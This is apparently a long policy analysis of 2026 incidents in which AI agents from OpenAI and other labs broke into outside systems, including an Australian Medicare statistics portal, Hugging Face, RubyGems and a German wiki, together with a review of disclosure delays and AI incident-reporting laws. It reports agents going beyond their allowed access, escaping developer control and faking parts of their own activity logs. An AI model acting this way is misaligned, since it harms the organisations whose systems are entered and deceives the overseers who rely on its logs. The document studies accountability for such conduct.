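Before they broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's agents had entered an Australian government statistics portal, disrupted a public library of software packages and taken over a disused German website. Models from Anthropic and Google also got into other organisations' systems. Hugging Face had caught its intruders and published an account before OpenAI came forward. The Australian government had not noticed the intrusion into its portal, so for about four weeks only OpenAI could decide whether anyone outside the company would hear of it.

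The Australian case also has the fullest record. On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament after a senator requested them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline from these documents.

### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, publishes totals for health spending and drug subsidies on a website popular with researchers. In June, OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics. When it had trouble finding them, it gained access to parts of the site that were closed to the public, according to a company statement reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*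 (Gibson, 2026). OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

The Medicare intrusion happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States). OpenAI did not notice at the time. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it began to review billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Its security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, and OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public two weeks later.

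| Stage | Australian dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Neither OpenAI nor Australia had noticed | 19 June to 12 August | 54 at most |
| OpenAI knew and Australia did not | 12 August to 10 September | 29 at least |
| OpenAI had sent its email but the public did not know | 10 to 24 September | 14 |

Public criticism focused on the gap between the intrusion and the email, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) counts as 84 days. That figure combines a US date with an Australian one, and the gap was 83 days in either country's time. OpenAI could not have reported the intrusion during the first 54 days because its monitoring had failed to detect it. After learning of the intrusion, OpenAI delayed disclosure for another 29 days.

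Late detection and late notification need different remedies. If a 72-hour deadline like the one in EU privacy law had applied, Australia would have heard 26 days sooner. Prompt detection could have saved up to 54 days, but a deadline that starts at discovery doesn't encourage it.

### What OpenAI told Services Australia

OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. The five-paragraph email was about a "security vulnerability", though OpenAI did write that its own model had found the flaw, read parts of some internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI also offered to brief the agency's security staff.

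In the email, OpenAI wrote that it had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials", but its public statement less than three weeks later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Services Australia needed to know this, because an agency would normally replace its credentials at once if it learned that an intruder had them. OpenAI may have corrected this privately in the meantime, and it may not have known on 10 September that the email was wrong. At Blackbaud, by contrast, staff knew within days that a similar reassurance was false.

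The error also weakens OpenAI's explanation for the delay. The company said it had meant to give the agencies a detailed account once it finished its investigation, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. But after a four-week wait, Services Australia got a short email that was wrong about the credentials. Gallagher said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September.

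Even after that briefing, Albanese said he assumed the agent had focused on medicine spending for commercial reasons. OpenAI published its explanation a few days later, saying the model had been working on a training task.

OpenAI's review also found activity at three other Australian bodies. A model obtained configuration data and system logs from a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales. Agents retrieved survey totals and configuration data from the Victorian health department, and OpenAI said it was unclear whether this information was meant to be publicly accessible. OpenAI also disclosed that agents had tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

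### The government's own delay

News of the email spread slowly inside the Australian government.

| Date in September | Days after the email | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0 | The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. and nobody read it that day |
| 11th | 1 | Services Australia's security team found it in a daily check of the inbox |
| 14th | 4 | The team began testing whether the flaw was real and alerted the agency's technology executives |
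| 15th | 5 | The team confirmed the flaw, and the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity |
| About the 19th | 9 | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the intrusion |
| 22nd | 12 | Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details |
| 24th | 14 | Albanese announced the intrusion from New York, where it was still the 23rd |

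OpenAI probably caused some of this delay by sending its email to an inbox for reports of security flaws. Staff who check such an inbox usually hear from outside researchers, so they start by testing whether the reported flaw exists. Uber had also used a channel meant for security research, its bug bounty programme, but it did so to hide a theft, whereas OpenAI admitted in the email that its model had gained access.

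That admission makes the rest of the delay harder to blame on OpenAI. The email named the intruder and offered a briefing, but the agency took 12 days to ask OpenAI for details. Some delay before the public announcement was reasonable, because publicity could have drawn attackers to the portal while it was still open. The government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. The tabled messages show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the intrusion before ministers were ready.

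Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Marles said Altman did not mention the intrusion, according to Guardian reporting cited by Bot Mutiny. OpenAI's security team had known about it for weeks, but it is not clear whether Altman knew.

### The apology and the inquiries

Albanese spoke to Altman before making the announcement. He then told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and had done so in an unacceptable way (Fortune, *'Expressed my disappointment'*, 2026). Marles described the information as "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public, but he was concerned that nobody had asked the agent to break in.

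In a brief first response, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had notified the organisations and was giving them technical information (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), writing that it "should have handled our response better". Albanese then described OpenAI as constructive and open in its dealings with the government since the announcement (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026).

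On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry into AI in Sydney, where he apologised again and described new internal measures (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The company admitted that its initial responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). Altman did not attend, and Pearlman noted in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) that his absence spared the company some attention.

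The government set up a taskforce to investigate the intrusion and consider whether anyone had committed a crime. It also ordered a rapid review of AI-related cyber incidents, and Albanese said investigators would ask why Australia's security agencies had missed this one. Information Age reports that the case has strengthened the government's argument for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. None of these steps has immediate consequences for OpenAI, although a new law could eventually have consequences for every developer.

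A criminal case over the intrusion would be difficult. Fischer and Presta point out that US computer crime law requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, and that identifying a responsible person is hard when an AI system acts on its own. Australian prosecutors might face a similar problem. A case over the late notice would be no easier, at least if it were modelled on the prosecution of Uber's security chief. His conviction depended on an open federal inquiry and on false agreements with the hackers, whereas OpenAI itself reported the intrusion.

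OpenAI says it has since added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring of research models. These changes could shorten the time before anyone notices an intrusion, but OpenAI would still decide separately how soon to tell the victim.

### The German website and RubyGems

Independent researchers, rather than OpenAI, revealed the other two incidents. The first involved DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A team led by the Nightingale Collective reported on 4 September that AI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts there. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

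A week later, three of the same researchers published a second report, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026). They traced disruptive activity on RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, to OpenAI's agents. The activity ran from 5 May to 18 June, and at its height in May the RubyGems team stopped new users from signing up for four days. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* that the company initially responded by looking into the claim.

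OpenAI later accepted part of the report. It said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information, but that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The researchers had worked only from material the agents left in public, so they could not see the agents' reasoning or tell whether the attempts had succeeded, both of which OpenAI's records could show.

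RubyGems had known since May that it was under attack, but not by whom. Kitts and colleagues found that OpenAI had not told the RubyGems team that it was responsible for the attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, saw two possible reasons and thought both were bad. Either OpenAI still could not find the activity in its own records, even after the Hugging Face intrusion, or it had found the activity and decided not to contact RubyGems.

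The Medicare case makes the first explanation more plausible. OpenAI's review of old runs did not find a June intrusion until August, so it could easily have missed others. But after finding that intrusion, OpenAI also waited weeks to tell the victim. The second explanation would be more serious, because RubyGems volunteers and security companies spent months without knowing who was behind the attack or why.

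OpenAI did not formally report either incident to the EU AI Office, though it did report the Hugging Face intrusion. Euractiv inferred that the company might be reading the EU's duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly. Honda admitted that its own narrow reading of a reporting rule was a mistake, but the EU's rule is less clear about how serious an incident has to be, so a narrow reading of it may turn out to be right.

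### Google and Anthropic

Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta. This delay is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 29 days of silence towards Australia, which measures the time until the victim heard rather than the public. A company that warns its victims quickly does less harm than one that leaves them unaware, even if it is slow to tell the public.

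When an outside lab tests a developer's model, each company may assume that the other will report an intrusion. OpenAI alone controlled the Medicare model, so it was clear that OpenAI should have contacted Services Australia.

Anthropic published a detailed report on the intrusions by its own models. Fischer and Presta cite it and OpenAI's report on Hugging Face as evidence that frontier labs are doing more to govern themselves. The table compares the incidents, with a dash where the accounts above leave a point unclear.

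| Incident | Access | Lab's discovery | First told | Made public by | Consequence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June, US time | By 12 August | Services Australia, 10 September | The prime minister, 24 September | Taskforce, review, parliamentary hearing |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | 5 May to 18 June | – | RubyGems heard nothing from OpenAI before the researchers' report | Researchers, 11 September | Contact from the EU AI Office |
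| German website (OpenAI) | May | – | – | Researchers, 4 September | OpenAI promised reporting rules |
| Three companies (Google) | – | – | – | Google, after a press query, nearly two months later | – |
| Other organisations (Anthropic) | – | – | – | Anthropic's own report | EU information request |

In most of these cases, the lab spoke publicly soon after an outsider found something. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and acknowledged the German website a day after the researchers did. Google responded to a newspaper. Amir, Levi and Livne found that managers of listed companies similarly tended to disclose a cyberattack once investors already suspected one.

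Medicare is a partial exception, because OpenAI reported an intrusion that nobody in Australia had detected and the victim might never have found. OpenAI may have felt some pressure, because it emailed less than a week after the report on the German website, when researchers were looking for more traces of its agents. Its stated plan to finish its investigation first would also explain the timing.

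### Whether the more open labs fared better

Anthropic received official attention even though it had published its own report. The EU AI Office sent information requests to both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic appeared before the same Australian committee. Anthropic and Google, which waited for a reporter's call, are both defendants in the suit that four advocacy groups brought in November. In late September both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Fischer and Presta describe it as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits, which applies to all the signatories regardless of what they had disclosed.

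OpenAI has fared worst. It is the only lab that California has sued over its agents' intrusions, and the Australian taskforce is examining its conduct. But its agents were behind the most serious known intrusion and several others, so the harsher treatment may reflect what the agents did more than how OpenAI reported it. There are too few labs, and their incidents differ too much, to isolate the effect of candour.

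OpenAI's own incidents offer a closer comparison, and the one it reported drew the harsher response. The intrusion it reported to Australia led to a taskforce, a possible criminal investigation and a public rebuke from a prime minister. OpenAI told RubyGems nothing about the intrusion there, which by mid-September had led to contact with the EU AI Office but no announced penalty. Under Kaplow and Shavell's model, reporting should instead reduce the penalty, with the largest discount for incidents that the authorities would probably never have discovered.

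This contrast supports only limited conclusions. The victim in the Medicare case was a national government, which can set up a taskforce, while RubyGems cannot. Albanese also objected to when and how OpenAI gave notice, not to the disclosure itself, and his tone softened within a week of the announcement. He would probably have responded better if OpenAI had called a senior official earlier. Even so, a lawyer at another lab who compared the two cases might conclude that reporting an undetected intrusion is riskier than staying silent.

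### Whether notices became faster

OpenAI changed its stated policy on 16 September, when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for investigating and disclosing unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. It also released six reports that day on behaviour from the previous six months. One of the framework's aims is to speed up reporting, according to Euractiv.

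The framework appeared six days after the email to Services Australia, while the government was still working out what had happened. Australians learned of the intrusion from their prime minister a week later. OpenAI may have had good reason to hold back at that stage, since the portal's owner needed time to secure it. Public reports on how models misbehave are useful to researchers and regulators, but an organisation whose systems a model has entered needs a private warning much sooner.

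It is too early to say whether such warnings now arrive faster, because all the OpenAI intrusions described here happened between May and July, before the framework existed. A test would need a later intrusion for which it is known when the agent got in, when the lab found out and when the victim heard. A disclosure policy can most directly shorten the time between the lab finding out and the victim hearing, which was at least 29 days for Medicare.

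The known cases are also an incomplete sample. California says OpenAI has not disclosed some incidents. If any of these involved outside organisations that still have not been told, the true delays are longer than any in the table. Outsiders could calculate the Medicare delay because Albanese and OpenAI gave the main dates in September, and the tabled correspondence later made them more precise. A private company that receives a late warning may never publish the dates.

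## What AI incident reporting laws require of frontier labs

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU AI Act already required frontier labs to report certain incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 will add similar duties on 1 January 2027. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the known AI agent intrusions has clearly met the reporting threshold in the three state laws.

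| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ calculations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
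| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

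### What California counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which cover four kinds of event.

1. Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
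3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

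The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

SB 53 does little about incomplete disclosure. A developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report", but the law does not expressly require it to, even if the original report left out the most serious fact. NHTSA, by contrast, required Cruise to file an update on the tenth day. SB 53 does ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. For large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, the ban also covers misleading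 statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. But the ban does not mention incident reports, and it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

The public will not see the reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. Officials can pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether labs have had no reportable incidents or have failed to report those they had. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that oversees the law, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", Mission Local reported.

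Employees could reveal an incident that their company has not reported. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports it receives with directors and officers every quarter. The OpenAI team's May warning might have reached senior managers through such a channel, but only if someone on the team had seen the agents' behaviour as a catastrophic danger.

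### What lawmakers removed

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written that bill, then wrote SB 53 as a narrower replacement, and lawmakers narrowed it again before it passed. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes and says they answered opponents' concerns. Lawmakers limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. Anthropic supported the bill, and two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

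The good-faith exception is easy to defend, because a company will get some facts wrong in its first account of an incident. The judge in the SolarWinds case made a similar allowance. The lower penalty is harder to justify. Only large frontier developers can be fined, and $1 million is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, or about 18 minutes of revenue for a lab that takes in $30 billion a year.

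New York scaled back its law in much the same way. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an earlier version that required developers to report events suggesting a model could cause critical harm, including a model acting without a user's request. That version set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

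### How New York and Illinois differ from California

New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy California's four incident categories almost word for word, along with its rule on misleading statements and the good-faith exception to that rule. Both states keep the reports confidential and make amended reports optional.

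The main improvement is the deadline. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot gain time by delaying a formal decision, as it might under the SEC's cybersecurity rule. New York's wording is less clear, because it allows 72 hours from either a formal determination or a reasonable belief and does not specify which applies if the two come weeks apart.

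New York's new office can write rules and may consider requiring further information after an incident. It could close the gap on incomplete reports this way without new legislation. Both states also require large developers to file a statement identifying their owners and contacts before they develop or operate a frontier model there. A company that fails to file, or to correct false information in the statement, can be fined $1,000 a day. The filing requirement is closer to registration than to the driverless permits that Cruise lost, since neither law expressly allows officials to suspend a lab over a poor incident report.

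Of the three states, only Illinois requires yearly independent audits, starting in 2028. Audits helped uncover Honda's missing reports, but the Illinois audits cover the part of the law on safety frameworks and transparency, not the part on incident reports. An auditor could still examine how a lab identifies critical safety incidents, because the lab's framework must describe this. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), four days before OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

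### Article 55 and the EU code of practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The EU presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American figure, falls into this category. Providers must "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several specified outcomes.

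- A person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- A breach of EU legal obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- Serious harm to property or the environment

A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, sets fixed deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must update the report at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, whereas the state laws leave updates to the developer's discretion.

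The code also tries to make companies less reluctant to report serious incidents by stating that reporting one "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, reads this as an attempt to stop companies from arguing that borderline events fall below the threshold. He also points out that the AI Act never mentions near misses, while the code mentions them three times. A signatory has to reassess its safety framework if near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable, but it doesn't have to report the near misses themselves.

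Under EU law, the European Commission can fine a provider that supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a formal request. None of the state laws expressly penalises an incomplete account of an incident.

### The Hugging Face intrusion under the state definition

The table compares the intrusion with the four categories that California, New York and Illinois share.

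| Category | What fits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | None reported | Access to a frontier model's weights, and an injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without human oversight, by agents that had evaded OpenAI's control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | OpenAI lost control of its agents | A death or an injury |
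| Deceiving the developer | Agents faked parts of their own activity logs | Proof of a materially increased catastrophic risk |

The first three categories clearly do not apply. The fourth might, because it requires no injury. The exception for evaluations probably would not help OpenAI, since the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke agents into deceiving their developer. The deception must also have demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and SB 53 sets no standard for deciding whether it did. A lab could argue that cheating in a test is very different from killing 50 people, but about 700 agents joined the attack on a real company, and a lab whose agents falsify their logs is less likely to stop a more dangerous attack.

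Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean SB 53 to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. That describes the law fairly, but it does not settle whether the agents' deception fell into the fourth category. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its finding about the faked logs, so he may not have known of the strongest evidence for treating the intrusion as reportable.

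### The dispute over EU law

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the intrusion was reportable but that future ones may not be. The code of practice supports their view of this case, because its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches makes sense only if such breaches can be serious incidents. The Commission's guidelines also count such breaches as serious incidents.

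The opposing argument starts from the Act itself, which does not list cybersecurity breaches. Fischer and Presta note that the intrusion did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. They also note that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. The point about fundamental rights is the least certain, because the agents accessed five customer datasets. If any of those datasets held personal data, the intrusion might have involved a breach of EU privacy law.

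A second objection is that the Act may not apply to models that escape from a test, a question that Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The exclusion best fits OpenAI's research prototype, which the company never intended to release. It applies less clearly to any model that OpenAI already sold in the EU. The Commission could also argue that a test stops being a laboratory exercise once agents are inside another company's servers.

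Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers still contest the Act's reach. The code and guidelines provide good grounds for counting a cyberattack of this kind, but a court would have to start with the Act's list of harms, under which the intrusion is a borderline case at best. Hennis reached a similar conclusion about the German website that OpenAI's agents took over, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and the agents' messages on a dormant website fell far short of serious harm to property. He believed that OpenAI had filed a report on the takeover, which Euractiv contradicts, but his legal argument does not depend on the filing.

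### What a silent company would have risked

If a lab had discovered a similar intrusion in July 2026 and told nobody, it would have faced no penalty under the California officials' reading of SB 53, because it would not have had to report the intrusion. If a court put the deception in the fourth category, the maximum penalty for failing to report would have been $1 million. New York and Illinois could not have penalized the lab under their laws, which were not yet in force. From January 2027, a lab that failed to report an incident covered by all three state laws would risk penalties of up to $3 million in total for first violations.

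The EU fine could be far larger. For a lab with $30 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $900 million. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), but a lab that stayed silent into August would still have been in breach if it had a duty to report.

If honest reporting would cost a lab $100 million, and concealment would cost it the same amount plus a fine if discovered, the calculation in the first section shows when reporting would be cheaper. The chance of discovery would have to exceed 99% with a $1 million fine, but only 10% with a $900 million fine. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, though, and a lab confident that an incident falls below the threshold would expect no fine.

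No authority had announced a penalty under any of the four laws by early December 2026. The EU has gone furthest, but it was still collecting information in late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. Three advocacy groups have urged EU leaders to follow up with the Act's stronger measures, which include evaluating models, imposing fines and removing models from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what companies declare about themselves.

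The Medicare case exposed another gap in the laws. Neither Article 55 nor any of the three state laws requires a lab to tell an organisation that the lab's agents entered its systems. A lab could report an intrusion to the right government office on time without telling the victim, unless another law, such as a privacy law, required it to.

### Federal proposals and the White House accord

Congress has not passed an incident reporting law for frontier labs. The most relevant bill is Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its text is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill uses California's four incident categories but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them, so any loss of control of a frontier model or any unauthorised access to its weights would count.

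The Hugging Face intrusion would almost certainly qualify under that definition. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a lab could not be sure whether it had to report an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website. The bill would also require yearly audits of whether large developers follow their safety frameworks. Independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess labs with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

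The White House has so far relied on agreements with companies. In early August it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others and agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government did not publish the framework, which annoyed smaller labs. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has four layers of controls and audits, followed in late September. Two months later, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report when their agents break out. A lab that broke its promises under the accord might face public criticism or a claim that it had deceived consumers, but no fine for failing to report.

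A federal law could replace much of the state reporting system. All three state laws let a developer comply by following a federal reporting standard that state officials judge at least as strict. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal standard that included independent audits. The White House has also tried to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, so the state laws may not survive in their present form even if Congress does nothing.

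### Whether labs should report near misses

One reason for a high reporting threshold is that a small state office could overlook a serious incident among dozens of trivial reports. California alleges that OpenAI alone had more than 80 incidents in testing. Another reason is that reports contain sensitive material, and a detailed account of how agents escaped could reveal trade secrets or help an attacker repeat the method. California's lawmakers kept the reports out of public records partly because publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

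GovAI recommends a lower reporting threshold that would include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Its brief also recommends that independent investigators examine serious cases, and that developers preserve specified data and share what they learn with other labs. The EU requires neither outside investigations nor routine sharing of lessons, so other labs may learn nothing even from incidents that are reported there.

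A rule on near misses might have helped when one of OpenAI's teams noticed forbidden internet access in May. If SB 53 had covered that access, OpenAI would have owed California a report by mid-June, about four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Even if the state had done nothing with the report, someone at OpenAI would have had to write it and explain what the company was doing about the problem. The benefit depends on the team knowing about the duty and telling whoever files the reports, which is where Cruise and Blackbaud failed.

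The volume of reports is a real concern but easy to overstate. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 driver-assistance crash reports with NHTSA, so 80 reports from a frontier lab would not be an unusual burden for a properly staffed regulator. The greater danger is a vague definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI has reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs, and a duty to report every unexpected action could produce an enormous number of reports. A trigger based on what an agent did, such as entering another organisation's systems without permission, would be easier to apply than one based on "materially increased catastrophic risk". Labs could report those cases within days and list lesser near misses every three months. Large developers already send California confidential quarterly summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

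Confidential filing also addresses much of the concern about trade secrets and security, but if labs report near misses only to a government office, the public and other potential victims may still learn nothing about them. The office could reduce this problem by publishing how the failures happened, without the technical details an attacker would need.

Political support for changing SB 53 has grown since July. OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have publicly called for strengthening SB 53. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. Newsom's office replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's required yearly review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, so California's legislature would itself have to take up any change to the definition of a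 critical safety incident.

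## Which penalties changed what firms disclosed

The state and EU laws on AI incidents rely mainly on fines, but companies in the older cases faced a wider range of penalties. California suspended Cruise's permits, a jury convicted Uber's security chief, and several firms accepted years of extra reporting. If any of these penalties made companies more candid, the change should show in what they or their competitors reported next.

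### What would count as a change

The most direct evidence that a penalty changed disclosure would be a company reporting its next incident faster or more fully than the last. The comparison is fair only if the company could have hidden the later incident too. Uber confirmed its September 2022 breach the same day, but by then the intruder was talking to reporters.

A penalty would be more valuable if it also changed what the punished firm's competitors disclosed, since no regulator can punish every company. Those competitors would correct their old reports, or file fuller new ones, before anyone questioned them.

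In industries that file thousands of reports a year, researchers can also check whether the number of reports rises after a penalty. A rise is evidence that firms became more candid only if it cannot be explained by more incidents, a broader definition of what must be reported, or better detection. The best check is to compare the reports with a count the company does not control, such as one from automatic alarms or the separate list of airbag injuries that exposed Honda's omissions.

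### The cases compared

The last column shows how strong the evidence is that a penalty changed the company's later disclosure. The evidence that these companies withheld something is generally much stronger.

| Case | What the company withheld | How it came out | Delay | Main penalties | Later disclosure | Evidence that a penalty changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Its car dragged a pedestrian | Another agency told the DMV | 10 days to the DMV, 22 to the public | Permits suspended; $2.1 million; a criminal charge | Published its investigation; amended four old reports | Weak: the business closed within 14 months |
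| Honda | 1,729 deaths and injuries | NHTSA compared two lists | Up to 11 years | $70 million; outside audits | Added oral claims; checked its records every quarter | Weak: reporting improved before the fine |
| Fiat Chrysler | An unknown number of reports | NHTSA noticed a discrepancy | Up to 12 years | $70 million; extra monitoring | Filed the missing reports | Weak: no before-and-after count |
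| Tesla | 123 crash reports, suspected late | NHTSA noticed | Several months or more | None so far | Said it had fixed a data fault | None |
| Boeing | The wider range of its flight software | The first 737 MAX crash | About 2 years | $487 million in criminal fines; $200 million to the SEC | New rules for talking to regulators; poor factory records | Mixed |
| Uber | Theft of 57 million people's records | A new chief executive disclosed it | 1 year | $148 million; FTC order; security chief convicted | Told drivers of a 2026 breach within about a month | Moderate, but the cause is unclear |
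| Yahoo | Theft of its user database | Yahoo disclosed it during its sale | 21 months | $35 million to the SEC; lawsuits; a lower sale price | Named the breach in its filings | Weak: filings improved before the fine |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Warning signs seen in May | OpenAI's August report | 5 weeks after its first announcement | None so far | Published a reporting framework | Too early |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | The whole intrusion | OpenAI emailed the agency | At least 29 days | None so far | Published the same framework | Too early |

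Honda, Uber and Yahoo began to improve before they paid anything, so the payments cannot have prompted them to start. The prospect of a penalty may have influenced them, since all three were already dealing with regulators or lawsuits.

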